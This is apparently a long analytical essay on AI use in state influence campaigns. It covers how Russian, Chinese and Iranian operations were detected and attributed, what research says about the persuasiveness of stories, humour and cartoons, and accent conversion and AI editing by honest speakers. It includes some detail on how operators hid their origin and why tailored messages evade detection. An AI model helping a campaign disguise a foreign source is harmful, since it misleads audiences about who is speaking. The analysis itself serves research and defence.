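| Wolf News | Under 300 views per video | Graphika |
| Burke Institute operation | Few views for most posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for a typical Telegram channel | OpenAI |
| Iranian accounts posing as Americans | About 79,400 followers on Instagram | Combat Antisemitism Movement |
| Polexit videos | Nearly 200,000 views in total | Polskie Radio |
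| Pro-Trump avatars | Over 500,000 views for some posts | The Star |
| Video about soldiers and villas | 900,000 views | Euromaidan Press |
| Shadow Play | 120 million views in total | Sadek and Fulde-Hardy |

These figures measure different things, and some probably include bots. Shadow Play had produced more than 4,500 videos by 2023, so they averaged roughly 27,000 views each. Some had no comments, and the comments on others probably came from fake accounts. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that the network failed to engage real people. But viewers can absorb a video without commenting on it. Low engagement is good evidence that a video did not spread from person to person, but weaker evidence that it did not affect its viewers.

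Specialists who have compared many campaigns mostly agree that AI has increased the campaigns' volume more than their quality. In early 2023, researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford predicted that language models would make influence operations cheaper, larger and more persuasive. In November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine operations and found that production had become faster and larger but the output was still poor, with bad grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and profile pictures that carried AI watermarks. The operations reached few people beyond their own networks.

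The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. Of these, 147 (27%) involved AI, up from 41 in 2024 (EEAS, 2026). The EEAS judged much of the material to be of low quality and thought ordinary viewers could easily recognise the AI videos from two pro-Russian operations, Storm-1516 and Operation Overload.

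Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE), found that pro-Chinese networks used synthetic presenters and imitated American accents. Most of their AI-assisted operations had "a very limited impact", but some planted long Spanish articles critical of the United States in mainstream Latin American media. Unlike posts from anonymous accounts, those articles had to get past professional editors, and the outlet's reputation would have given readers a reason to trust them.

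All three assessments rest on evidence from 2025 or earlier, and Hanhijärvi stopped collecting data in September 2025. The avatar who changed her accent and the operators who disguised their Russian came later. Volume has probably kept growing too. *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (The Ukrainian Week, 2026) reports that Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos for Storm-1516 in the first three months of 2026.

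The EEAS saw little impact from Storm-1516's AI videos, whereas VIGINUM, a French government agency cited by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, thought the operation had already achieved very high visibility. Both could be right, because Storm-1516 also uses actors who pose as whistle-blowers and websites that mimic well-known media, and its visibility may come more from these than from its synthetic videos.

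### How investigators identify the origin

OpenAI identified the Burke Institute's promoters largely from what they typed. Their prompts were in Russian, and one operator kept asking for Russian-language summaries of what the Telegram channels had posted. The request to hide signs of being Russian was also strong evidence that they were, because an American who wants a comment polished has no reason to ask for that. Only the company that runs a model can see these prompts, so readers have just the polished comment to judge by.

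Website records can also connect a publisher to a state. About a dozen seemingly independent news sites, which Graphika named Falsos Amigos, used AI to translate and paraphrase articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. According to the EEAS, the sites relied on a web address that belonged to a company set up by Chinese state television. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also found CGTN's logo on some of the sites' thumbnail images.

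Investigators also look at when accounts post. Recorded Future noticed that Operation Undercut's accounts posted during Russian office hours and were silent on 7 January, Orthodox Christmas, and 9 May, Russia's Victory Day. Belarus observes both holidays, so the dates alone could not show that the operators were in Russia. But the accounts had also posted cartoons in the same style as some in files leaked from the Social Design Agency, with the same fonts and the same caricature of Volodymyr Zelensky.

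Text can carry traces of the model that wrote it. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 fake news sites run by Storm-1516. On 50 of the sites, they found signs that the operators had published a model's output without reading it. One article included a checklist in which the model confirmed that it had rewritten the text in French, removed references to other media, condemned Emmanuel Macron and Zelensky, and written positively about Vladimir Putin. In other articles, English words appeared in the French text, as in "Toutef however".

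These slips appeared in 238 articles, or 9% of the collection, so readers of most articles had no such clue. Both figures are approximate, because Icard and colleagues used another language model to find the slips and did not check its results against human judgements.

They then tried to work out which model the operators had used. Their method, RAIDAR, is based on the assumption that a language model asked to rewrite a text will change it less if AI wrote the original, because the text already follows patterns the model tends to produce. The researchers score the similarity of the two versions by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer version, and subtracting the result from one. If the longer version has 2,000 characters and the two are 600 edits apart, the score is 0.7.

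Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite the propaganda and 2,385 human-written articles from the French press. As they had predicted, the three models that Recorded Future already suspected, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, changed the propaganda less than the press articles. But so did two models from the French company Mistral, one of which showed the largest difference. Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more than the press articles. The test therefore supports the suspicion about Llama, but the results also fit the two Mistral models. The propaganda also differed from the press articles in purpose and style, which may have affected the scores.

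Identifying the model that wrote an article would not reveal which country the article came from, because anyone can download Llama or Mistral models. But it can help show that the same system produced articles on many sites, and investigators can then look for other evidence of who controls one of those sites.

People who come across a single clip have almost none of this evidence. They cannot read the operator's prompts or compare the posting times of 500 accounts, and the rewriting test took about 95 hours of graphics processor time per model. Anyone can run a reverse image search or look up website records, but viewers will rarely do so unless they are already suspicious. A platform that knows more could share some of that information, as X does by showing an account's location.

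Even professionals often fail to name an operator. The EEAS left 65% of its 2025 incidents unattributed, although it saw signs that they were coordinated with known Russian or Chinese networks. Oleksandr Bulin, summarising a BBC Verify investigation for the Ukrainian site Babel, described 43 fakes about the 2026 Winter Olympics that aimed to make Ukrainian athletes and fans look aggressive and corrupt. BBC Verify had for years followed the operation behind them, often called Matryoshka. According to Bulin, almost nothing is known about where it is based, who runs it or whether it has ties to the Kremlin. Babel nevertheless blamed "Russians" in its headline, and Recorded Future also calls the operation Russian.

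### The campaigns nobody caught

The campaigns described above are all ones that somebody noticed. If crude campaigns are easier to notice, the known cases will make AI propaganda look cruder than it is. If, hypothetically, 100 campaigns were running, half crude and half polished, and investigators caught 60% of the crude ones and 10% of the polished ones, they would find 30 crude campaigns and five polished ones. They might then conclude that six in seven campaigns are crude.

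If the operators improve so that only 20 of the 100 campaigns are crude, investigators will catch 12 crude campaigns and eight polished ones. The total falls from 35 to 20 because the campaigns have become harder to detect, but the drop could look like progress against foreign propaganda.

Investigators' findings also depend on where they can look. OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT, but it can't see a campaign that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, as Storm-1516 apparently did. The EEAS found 88% of its material on X, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from other platforms. It warns that its sample is selective and does not represent all foreign manipulation.

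Selection could also make the campaigns look more successful than they are, because journalists are more likely to write about a video with 900,000 views than one with 90, and a synthetic influencer whom Trump reposts attracts more scrutiny than hundreds he ignores. Covert campaigns are probably better made than the known cases suggest, but it's harder to tell whether their typical audience is larger or smaller.

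Leaked documents can reveal some of the work that investigators missed. In 2025, leaked files from the Chinese company GoLaxy described a system that profiles individual social media users and writes messages tailored to each of them. Hanhijärvi treats the files as evidence that China has used the company's technology in operations aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy wrote a few months after the leak that they had seen no compelling evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale campaign of this kind.

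Investigators might not have detected a system that writes a different message for every reader, even if one existed, because it would leave much less repetition for them to find. Recorded Future found Operation Undercut's accounts by searching for identical posts, and the pro-Trump avatars were recognizable partly because they shared the same captions and faces.

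## Iran's Lego-style videos and the effect of animation

Explosive Media, a small outlet in Tehran, was openly Iranian, yet its videos drew more views than most known covert campaigns. The fullest account of it is *Explosive Media* (2026) by RRM Canada, a Canadian government unit that tracks foreign information campaigns. On 25 June 2025 the outlet opened accounts on Telegram and Instagram, where it posted one-minute videos in Farsi about that month's war between Iran and Israel. Human hosts presented these early videos, and few people watched them.

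On 7 March 2026, a week after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the outlet began making videos in English with AI-generated figures that look like characters from the Lego films. The Danish toy company is not involved. *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) describes one video in which an Iranian commander raps at Donald Trump while Trump falls into a bullseye made of the "Epstein files", the US government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

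RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users watched the videos in March, but it also gives 83 million as the total number of views. Both can be right only if everyone watched exactly one video. The figure is best read as a count of views by a smaller, unknown number of people. If the average viewer watched four videos, for example, 83 million views would mean about 21 million people. The report also says that 200 million users "likely" saw at least one video, on the grounds that platforms kept deleting copies, but it doesn't explain how it got from 83 million to 200 million.

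The larger view counts in circulation cover more than the Lego-style videos. RRM Canada credits Iran's wider AI campaign with over a billion views, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. But ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) counted views of posts by about 40 accounts on X, many of which posed as news outlets. ISD had no firm evidence that a state backed these accounts, and Lego-style clips were only part of what they shared.

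### Whom the makers act for

Nobody disputes that Explosive Media is Iranian, but there is disagreement about whether it acts for the Iranian government. In a statement that PBS published, the group denied any connection and called itself "just a group of friends working voluntarily". A spokesman who goes by Mr Explosive at first made the same denial in a BBC interview in April, but under questioning he admitted that the government was a "customer". He had already told the BBC in Instagram messages that Iranian officials had commissioned several projects directly.

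By late November he was again calling the group independent, this time to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. According to Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), he said the group earned money from its music and that a member of the US military was donating part of their monthly salary.

RRM Canada thinks the outlet probably has links to Saeed Jalili, who represents the supreme leader on Iran's national security council. A host of the Farsi videos worked on Jalili's social media during his 2024 presidential campaign, and posts on Jalili's Telegram account later encouraged subscribers to follow the host at Explosive Media. The report dates this promotion to June 2025, but the posts it cites are from December 2024 and January 2025. The earlier dates fit the BBC's statement that the outlet's first videos appeared in early 2025, and suggest it was running some months before RRM Canada's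 starting point.

The group's internet access also suggests a link to the government. Most Iranians were offline during the war because the government had shut the internet down, and Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told McNeil that anyone able to make and upload such videos must be cooperating with the regime, officially or not. Mr Explosive said he used a "journalist internet" that the government had granted him. This is good evidence that the government permitted the videos, but weaker evidence that it ordered them. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says in RFE/RL's *Lego, Hip-Hop, And Deepfakes* that it remains unclear whether the makers take instructions from Tehran.

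The makers' country was public from the start, but the "customer" remark came about five weeks after the first English video, so everyone counted in RRM Canada's March figures had watched before it. Some of them may have thought volunteers made the videos. Others were told of a closer tie to the Iranian state than the evidence supported, because the British channel GB News shared one of the videos on TikTok with a caption crediting Iranian state television.

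### What changed in March 2026

Explosive Media's audience grew sharply after the outlet replaced its human hosts with toys, but this doesn't isolate the effect of animation because the outlet changed nearly everything else in the same week. The National (2026) describes its 2025 output as mostly political commentary from a young Iranian, and Small Wars Journal reports that the work was "rather primitive". The outlet also changed its name at some point, from the Persian Akhbar Enfejari ("Explosive News") to an English one.

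| | Before 7 March 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Farsi | English |
| Presenter | Human hosts | Toy figures |
| Form | Spoken commentary | Jokes and storylines set to rap |
| Main subjects | The June 2025 war and Iranian politics | Trump, Netanyahu, Epstein and the new war |
| Platforms | Telegram and Instagram | Also TikTok, Threads, Bluesky and others |
| World news | Little American interest after the 2025 war | A war with American forces in it |

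Any of these changes could have multiplied the views. English has more than ten times as many speakers as Farsi. Americans suddenly had a reason to watch videos about Iran, and TikTok, where the outlet had no account before, brought in more views than any other platform. A person rapping in English about Trump and Epstein during the first week of the war might also have done very well. Explosive Media didn't try that, so we can't tell from its view counts how much the Lego-style animation added.

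Iran's embassy accounts, which post openly under the government's name, offer a comparison from the same weeks. Before the war, they mostly posted about things like trade delegations. Afterwards some switched to mocking Trump, and To Vima reports an ISD finding that engagement with the embassies' accounts rose thirtyfold. War and jokes were apparently enough to produce this rise without hiding the source.

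Toy figures were not enough by themselves, either. Iranian state television had aired a Lego-style animation in June 2025 (The Jewish Press, 2025), and a Chinese Lego film mocked America's response to Covid in 2020. In March 2026 the state-run Revayat-e Fath institute released a two-minute Lego-style film about the war with no dialogue. *Iran deploys Lego-style animation in propaganda war with US, Israel* (AFP, 2026) reported that it had received tens of thousands of likes and shares by 10 March. Likes are much rarer than views, and AFP counted early, so its audience may have been closer in size to that of the film with English lyrics than these figures suggest. But if the film without dialogue did do worse, the other film's English lyrics are an obvious explanation.

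Explosive Media still posts in Farsi on Telegram, where some of its videos have toy figures and others have human hosts. Comparing view counts for the two kinds would hold the language, outlet, platform and war constant. Topics and music would still differ, and Telegram subscribers are an unusual audience, but this would test the effect of animation much better than comparing Farsi videos from 2025 with English ones from 2026. RRM Canada mentions both kinds of video but gives no separate figures for them.

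### Knowing the origin without noticing it

Removing the human speaker could have helped Iran in two ways. Viewers might not realise that the message is foreign, or they might know but see and hear nothing that keeps reminding them. They would hear a speaker's accent in every sentence, but they read a headline that says "Iranian propaganda" only once, before the song starts. Moustafa Ayad of ISD describes the second possibility when he says that the message comes from Lego versions of Iran's leaders, "who look like fun", rather than from the leaders themselves.

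Many viewers must have known the videos came from Iran. 404 Media (2026) introduced one viral clip as "an AI-generated LEGO movie out of Iran", and the BBC, CNN and the New York Times all covered the videos. The clips often have Iranian commanders as heroes, so it would have been hard to miss which side had made them, at least when a clip came from the original account.

Adam North of the University of Manchester takes the other view, arguing in The African Mirror's *Iran’s AI memes are reaching people who don’t follow the news* that the videos don't immediately look like foreign propaganda and that people used to getting their politics from late-night comedy barely notice a difference. This may well be true of people who see a reposted copy without the account name. The style also doesn't show where a video comes from, since plenty of people can make such videos. NEWSru.co.il's *Автором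 иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026) relays a New York Post report that a nurse in Milwaukee made some of the viral Lego-style clips that glorify Iran.

Nobody seems to have asked viewers whether they knew, while watching, that the videos came from Iran, so the share who didn't know is a guess. That share matters less than it might seem, because in experiments on known foreign sources, naming the source often did little to weaken the message. If that holds here, Iran had little to gain from hiding its role, and the Lego-style animation must have helped in some other way, perhaps by getting people to watch at all.

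### An audience that already agreed

The videos may have persuaded hardly anyone. Pursuit's *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran* argues that such propaganda gives people "a new ally in their fight" rather than trying to change their beliefs. If so, neither the accent nor the toys matter much, because viewers were happy to hear an Iranian say what they already thought.

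A fair amount of evidence supports this. A Pew poll that 404 Media cited in March found that 61% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the war. Narges Bajoghli, who studies Iranian media at Johns Hopkins University, told To Vima that the videos used conversations "already happening on both the left and right". Lesser points out that the makers even used rainbow imagery, despite Iran's treatment of gay people, and that sympathetic Americans were apparently suggesting what to put in the next video.

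People who agree with a clip are also more likely to see it. Of every 100 Americans, 61 oppose the war. If they were twice as likely as the other 39 to watch a clip that mocked it, they would make up about three-quarters of its viewers (122 of every 161).

*Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers related evidence on what people share. It examined 9,012 Bluesky posts from the feeds of 19 accounts that behaved like earlier Iranian operations. Posts that played on divisions over the war within Western countries received an estimated 41% more reposts than the study's baseline, while posts that celebrated Iran's military or presented it as a victim received 35% fewer. The accounts mostly circulated within their own communities. CSIS doesn't claim that Iran ran them, and the Lego clips may have spread differently on TikTok, where an algorithm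 chooses what people see.

The main objection is that the videos may have reached people who didn't already agree with them. Emerson Brooking, a disinformation expert whom North quotes, thinks they reached "politically uninvested people" who would otherwise have ignored the war, and such people wouldn't have formed an opinion about it. Settling this would require a survey of viewers, because the published view counts aren't broken down by opinion or interest in politics.

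Viewers who already agree with a video can also learn false things from it. In early April, US special forces rescued an American airman whose plane had come down in Iran. An Explosive Media video showed Iranian forces capturing him, and Mr Explosive told the BBC that the Americans' real aim had been to steal uranium. A partisan American influencer on TikTok then told her followers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate" and had been the first to report a special operation for uranium. She may already have opposed the war, in which case an opinion poll on it would miss the videos' influence on her, but she was now repeating a specific claim from one side's propaganda and recommending the source.

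### Stories and jokes

Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Why Iranian Propaganda Is Getting Uncomfortably Good* offers two reasons why the format might persuade. It claims that the toys evoked nostalgia before viewers noticed the politics, and that humour lowers resistance. It gives no data, but psychologists have tested versions of both ideas.

Psychologists call absorption in a story *narrative transportation*. In experiments that Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published in 2000, students read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. More absorbed readers were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom, and they found fewer false notes in it. Presenting the story as fact or fiction made little difference, which is relevant to videos that nobody could mistake for footage. But much of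 this evidence is correlational, and people who already feared psychiatric patients might have found the story more gripping.

The usual explanation for the effect is that absorbed readers think of fewer objections, or do less *counterarguing*, because objecting to a story means stepping out of it for a moment. The average effect is modest. In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled experiments on stories and found that exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched it and 0.19 with matching attitudes. On the measure used for the hiring bias against accents, a random person who had seen the story would agree with it more than one who hadn't about 61% of the time. Stories on screen weren't clearly more persuasive than stories in print.

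AI video does not seem to be unusually persuasive either. In *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations*, people received a foreign policy scenario as a short text, a long text, a long text with images or an AI-generated video. The video moved their policy preferences no more than the long text did, and may have moved them slightly less than the text with images.

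Whether a two-minute rap counts as a story is debatable. It has characters and a villain who gets what he deserves, but viewers have little time to become absorbed in it. Research on jokes is probably a closer match. Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne (2007) gave students comic material about social issues. The funnier the students found it, the less they argued with it, but the more readily they dismissed it as only a joke. These reactions work against each other, which helps explain why humour has such small effects overall. A 2018 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.13 between humour and persuasion, which works out at about 57%, compared with 61% for stories.

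People who dismiss a message as a joke may later stop discounting it. Nabi and her colleagues found some evidence that the funny messages gained influence over the following week, as if students had remembered the point and forgotten that it came from a comedian. This resembles the sleeper effect in older studies of distrusted sources. In 1988 Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues found that the effect appeared reliably only when people learned the reason for distrust after the message, as happens when someone laughs at a clip and then sees in the comments that it is Iranian. NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup* suggests that many viewers didn't take the videos seriously but forwarded them anyway. If so, a survey on the day they watched would probably understate the effect, while one a month later might not, but nobody has published either kind of survey.

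### Trusting a cartoon

Advertisers have used cartoon characters as spokesmen for about a century. In 2004, Judith Garretson and Ronald Niedrich studied why people trust these characters. Trust was higher when the character seemed expert, suited the product and brought back memories. People who trusted the character liked the brand more, and this link was stronger among those who had little experience with the brand.

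That last result may apply to Iran's videos, since most Americans have never been to Iran and have little experience of their own to weigh against a likable toy. The makers also used nostalgia for another company's product. Mr Explosive told the BBC that the group chose the Lego style "because it is a world language". But people know that a company puts a character on a cereal box to sell them cereal. The advertising research doesn't show whether affection for a toy lasts once viewers know that a government at war commissioned the video.

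Cartoons may have another advantage over realistic avatars because viewers don't mistake them for real people and then discover that they are fake. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) tested realistic video and found that viewers rated a message as less credible when both the pictures and narration were synthetic (5.64) than in the baseline video (6.18). A person who had watched the baseline would rate the message higher than a person who had watched the synthetic version about 62% of the time. People who notice that a newsreader is fake may feel tricked, whereas a toy version of Trump is obviously not real. The study didn't include cartoons, so it can't show that they avoid this loss of credibility.

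### Views and persuasion

The analysts most impressed by the videos mostly measured attention. McNeil reported in April that the memes had millions of views but that the extent of their influence was unclear, and it still is.

The same number of views could mean very different numbers of people persuaded, as two sets of invented assumptions show. If the average viewer watched four videos, three-quarters of viewers already agreed and the videos changed the minds of 5% of the rest, then with 83 million views they persuaded about 260,000 people worldwide. If the average viewer watched two, half already agreed and the videos changed the minds of a fifth of the others, they persuaded more than 4 million, or 16 times as many.

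We can't isolate the videos' effect from public opinion either. Most Americans already disapproved of the handling of the war in March, when the videos were new, and petrol prices and the falling stock market gave them other reasons to disapprove.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To measure the effect of the Lego-style animation, researchers would have to vary the speaker and keep everything else the same. Six groups would watch videos with the same script and music. Two groups would see a human speaker with an Iranian accent, two would see the same actor without the accent, and two would see a cartoon voiced with the accent-free recording. Within each pair, researchers would tell one group that an outlet working for the Iranian government had made the video and tell the other nothing about the source. A seventh group would watch something unrelated, to measure how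 much opinions change without any propaganda.

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The actor with and without an accent, source not named | The effect of the accent |
| The cartoon and the accent-free actor, source not named | The effect of replacing a visible human with a toy |
| The cartoon with and without a named source | The effect of concealing who made it |
| The effect of naming the source on the cartoon and on the accented actor | Whether a cartoon makes a known origin easier to ignore |

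If the videos helped Iran by hiding their source, the cartoon should lose much of its influence once people know the source. If the toy figures let people forget a source they know, naming it should reduce the cartoon's influence less than the accented actor's. If the videos only entertained people who already agreed, all six versions should do about equally well, and none should change the minds of people who supported the war. To check this, the researchers would have to recruit supporters and opponents of the war and record their opinions well before showing them anything.

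The last comparison in the table needs a large sample. A study with about 390 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. To detect a difference of the same size in how much naming the source matters for two kinds of speaker, it would need about 780 people in each group, or some 4,700 across all six. That is still fewer than in the TikTok experiment on Chinese influencers, so the study is feasible.

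Researchers should ask participants about a specific factual claim as well as their general opinions, because of cases like the airman. They should also ask how funny and how clear each version was, since a joke may seem less funny if listeners struggle with the accent. They should ask again a month later, but this creates an ethical problem because participants would spend the month believing something false. Researchers could avoid this by using a true claim that few people have heard and checking whether participants believe it.

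Finally, some participants should be free to scroll past the videos, as most were in the TikTok experiment. Judging from the Iranian case, animation's most plausible advantage is that people stop to watch toy figures when they would have skipped a man in a studio talking about the Strait of Hormuz.

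## Accent conversion, dubbing and AI-edited writing by honest speakers

Most people who use AI to sound less foreign are not propagandists. By June 2025, at least 42,000 call-centre agents in India, including some at the French outsourcing firm Teleperformance, were using software that altered their accents, according to The Washington Post's *Indian call centres are using AI to sound American* (2025). By comparison, Operation Undercut, the Russian campaign whose AI voices had no foreign accent, ran a little over 500 accounts. The agents work for the companies whose customers they help, and they know as much about a refund as an American colleague would. But their customers lose the same cue to where a speaker comes from.

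### How accent conversion works

Accent conversion changes a speaker's pronunciation while keeping her words and, as far as possible, her voice. The software first cuts the audio into slices a few hundredths of a second long and estimates which speech sound she was making in each. It then maps those sounds to the target accent. If a speaker from Delhi begins "think" with something close to a *t*, the software substitutes the *th* an American would use. It may also adjust the stress and melody of the sentence. Finally, it generates new audio from the altered sounds and a numerical description of the speaker's voice.

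Older systems needed a native speaker's recording of the same sentence to copy, which ruled out live conversation. Teleperformance's software was developed by Sanas, a Californian company whose co-founder Shawn Zhang says in HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'* that its program converts speech in 200 milliseconds on the agent's laptop. In *The AI startup erasing call center worker accents*, Chan (2022) describes a demonstration in which a man calling from Bangalore sounded like Chan's friends in Brooklyn, except that the stress fell on the wrong syllable of "technology". The short delay may explain the error, because the program has little of a long word to work with before the new audio has to start.

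Accent conversion can make speakers sound less foreign without making them easier to understand. In *Evaluating Methods for Ground-Truth-Free Foreign Accent Conversion* (2023), listeners rated the strength of speakers' accents from 1 to 9. One method reduced the average for non-native speakers from 6.06 to 4.18, compared with 1.49 for native speakers. But the share of words that speech recognition software got wrong rose from 12.3% to 52.7%, and listeners thought the original and converted clips came from the same person only 45.7% of the time. Commercial tools are probably much better now, though most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them.

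Accent conversion can help when it is done well. *Disentangling segmental and prosodic factors to non-native speech comprehensibility* (2024) found, in a fairly small sample, that giving non-native speakers native-like pronunciation made them easier for Americans to understand. It also proposed using the method to study credibility. Researchers could play the same woman's statement with and without her accent, keeping the rest of her voice nearly the same. This would fix a weakness of the 2010 trivia experiments, which used only three speakers for each kind of accent.

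### Dubbing in a cloned voice

Dubbing changes the language as well. The software transcribes a speech, translates the text and reads out the translation in a *cloned voice*, a synthetic copy of the speaker's own. It may also adjust the speaker's lips to match. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that cloned voices sound as human as real ones. Unlike a speaker who uses accent conversion, a dubbed speaker doesn't choose the words the audience hears, usually can't check the translation, and may appear fluent in a language she has never studied.

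A dubbed speaker can keep a foreign accent. In January 2024 the Argentine president, Javier Milei, spoke in Spanish at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and an AI-dubbed English version that reproduced his voice with a Spanish accent spread online. Viewers could follow his argument and still hear that he was foreign.

In October 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, said the city had been making recorded calls in which his cloned voice spoke Mandarin, Yiddish and other languages he doesn't speak. He said people had been stopping him in the street to tell him they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. The calls told residents about things like city hiring events, so nobody was misled about whom he acted for. But a politician who learns a community's language shows that he has made an effort for its members, and Adams got some credit for that without learning the languages.

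Narendra Modi's party also published AI-dubbed versions of his speeches in regional languages for India's 2024 election. There was no comparison group, so their effect on voters is unknown.

### Accent software in call centres

Kartikeya Kumar, an agent in Gurgaon, near Delhi, used to imitate dialogue from Marvel films and sing Metallica songs to lose his accent. In 2023, Teleperformance introduced accent-conversion software at his office. "Now the customer doesn't know where I am located," he told the Washington Post, adding that he was happy if the caller was. March (2025) reported in *Everise Neutralizes Foreign Contact Center Agent Accents with AI* that the outsourcing firm Everise had since installed a similar tool on 10,000 seats and planned to extend it to 28,000 agents.

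Zhang says clients report shorter calls, fewer hang-ups and more satisfied agents, including some who were sceptical at first. These are a vendor's claims, and even if they are accurate, the change of accent may not be the cause. Deccan Herald reported that Teleperformance combines the software with background noise cancellation, and quieter calls would also be shorter. Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination at Queen's University in Canada, told HR Reporter that people often blame an agent's accent for problems caused by a bad line.

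The software can also make real speakers sound fake. A writer in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) reviewed two calls that began in an ordinary human voice and turned robotic within a minute. The callers had probably switched on an accent tool, but the agents who answered took them for AI bots. Babel and Cardoso (2026), in *Accentism for profit?*, write that customers become abusive when an agent's accent strikes them as fake, for instance because the vocabulary doesn't match it. Call-centre workers noticed this before the software existed, when employers were training them to change their accents.

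In Canada the dispute has been about jobs. On 30 April 2026 Roch LeBlanc of the union Unifor told a parliamentary committee that at least one of the three big telephone companies was masking the accents of offshore agents, according to Global News. Rogers and Bell denied it. Telus Digital, which runs call centres for Telus and other companies, had already announced it was using such a tool, but Telus told HR Reporter that it did not currently use the tool on calls with its own Canadian subscribers. Telus also promised to tell customers more clearly when AI was altering a voice.

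United Steelworkers' *CTWA calls for federal leadership on use of AI* (2026), a statement from three unions, called the practice misleading and blamed automation and offshoring for the loss of more than 20,000 telecom jobs over 10 to 15 years. The unions have a point, since some customers care where a company employs people. But an accent is a poor guide to where a worker is. An immigrant answering phones in Winnipeg may sound just like a colleague in Manila, and a customer who wants to punish offshoring could easily punish her instead.

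### Writing that sounds native

AI editing also removes signs of where writers come from, often without their intending it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or paragraph, which the writer could edit. Writers changed only 23% of these versions and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. Another 10,017 people, who did not know AI was involved, rated both kinds of paragraph and guessed what the writers were like.

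| Readers' impression | Change with AI help |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 points out of 100 |
| Clear | +9.5 points |
| Confident | +7.8 points |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 points |
| Angry | −3.7 points |
| Native English speaker | Odds 4.1 times as high |
| More educated | Odds 5.3 times as high |
| Higher income | Odds 4.4 times as high |

The odds that readers took a writer for a native speaker were 4.1 times as high for AI-assisted paragraphs as for unaided ones. If readers took 80% of the unaided writers for native speakers, which is odds of four to one, they would take 94% of the AI-assisted writers for native speakers, or about 16 to one. Most of the writers probably were native speakers, so many of the changed guesses may have been correct. The wrong guesses would be about the immigrants in the sample, whose writing no longer set them apart.

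Readers also trusted and agreed with the AI-assisted writers slightly more. In one follow-up, each reader had 20 pence and could give some to a paragraph's author, who would receive three times the amount and could return a share. AI-assisted authors got 1.56 pence more on average. In another, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' opinions by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale. Both effects were larger where the AI had changed readers' impressions most. But in those cases the writer's own paragraph was often weak, so readers may have responded to a better paragraph, regardless of what they thought about the writer's background.

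Most writers said they didn't want AI to change how extreme they seemed or what background readers assumed they had, but they accepted its text anyway. Warning them about these effects made no reliable difference. When Röttger and colleagues had a program pick the version likely to distort a writer's opinion least, the shift towards extremity roughly halved, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The sample was meant to represent the UK as a whole, so it provides little evidence about people who write in English as a second language, some of whom might want to pass for native speakers.

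Readers rarely suspect that AI was involved, as Zhu and Molnar found with their emails, all of which ChatGPT had drafted. Telling readers that AI might have written an email made them only slightly more suspicious. Impressions averaged 0.39 when readers believed a person had written the email, −0.94 when they believed AI had, and 0.13 when the researchers said it could be either. The last figure is about a fifth of the way from the human average to the AI average, as if those readers thought there was a 19% chance that AI had written the email.

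This puts an honest foreign writer in an awkward position, because admitting the help can make her look lazy, while saying nothing lets readers overestimate her English. Readers may be more forgiving when the help is only with language. Zhu and Molnar cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which readers judged an AI-assisted apology less harshly when the writer had used AI only to translate or correct grammar. Some writers hide their use of AI for other reasons. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 office workers and found that they saw removing the signs of AI as evidence of professional skill.

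### The unfair penalty

The idea of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads people to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves, comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Her best-known example is from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in 1930s Alabama disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is black, despite strong evidence that he is innocent. The jurors wrong him as someone who knows what happened, and they fail to learn the truth from him.

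Fricker gives accent as an example of a feature that can lower a speaker's credibility, especially when two people meet only once. *Familiarity Determines Whether Accent Affects Attitudes and Behaviors of the Listener* supports the point about strangers. In simulated hiring and investment decisions, Chinese participants trusted strangers with a Henan accent less than strangers who spoke standard Mandarin, but the difference disappeared for acquaintances. An agent on a service call is nearly always a stranger to the customer, and the call is too short for them to become acquainted.

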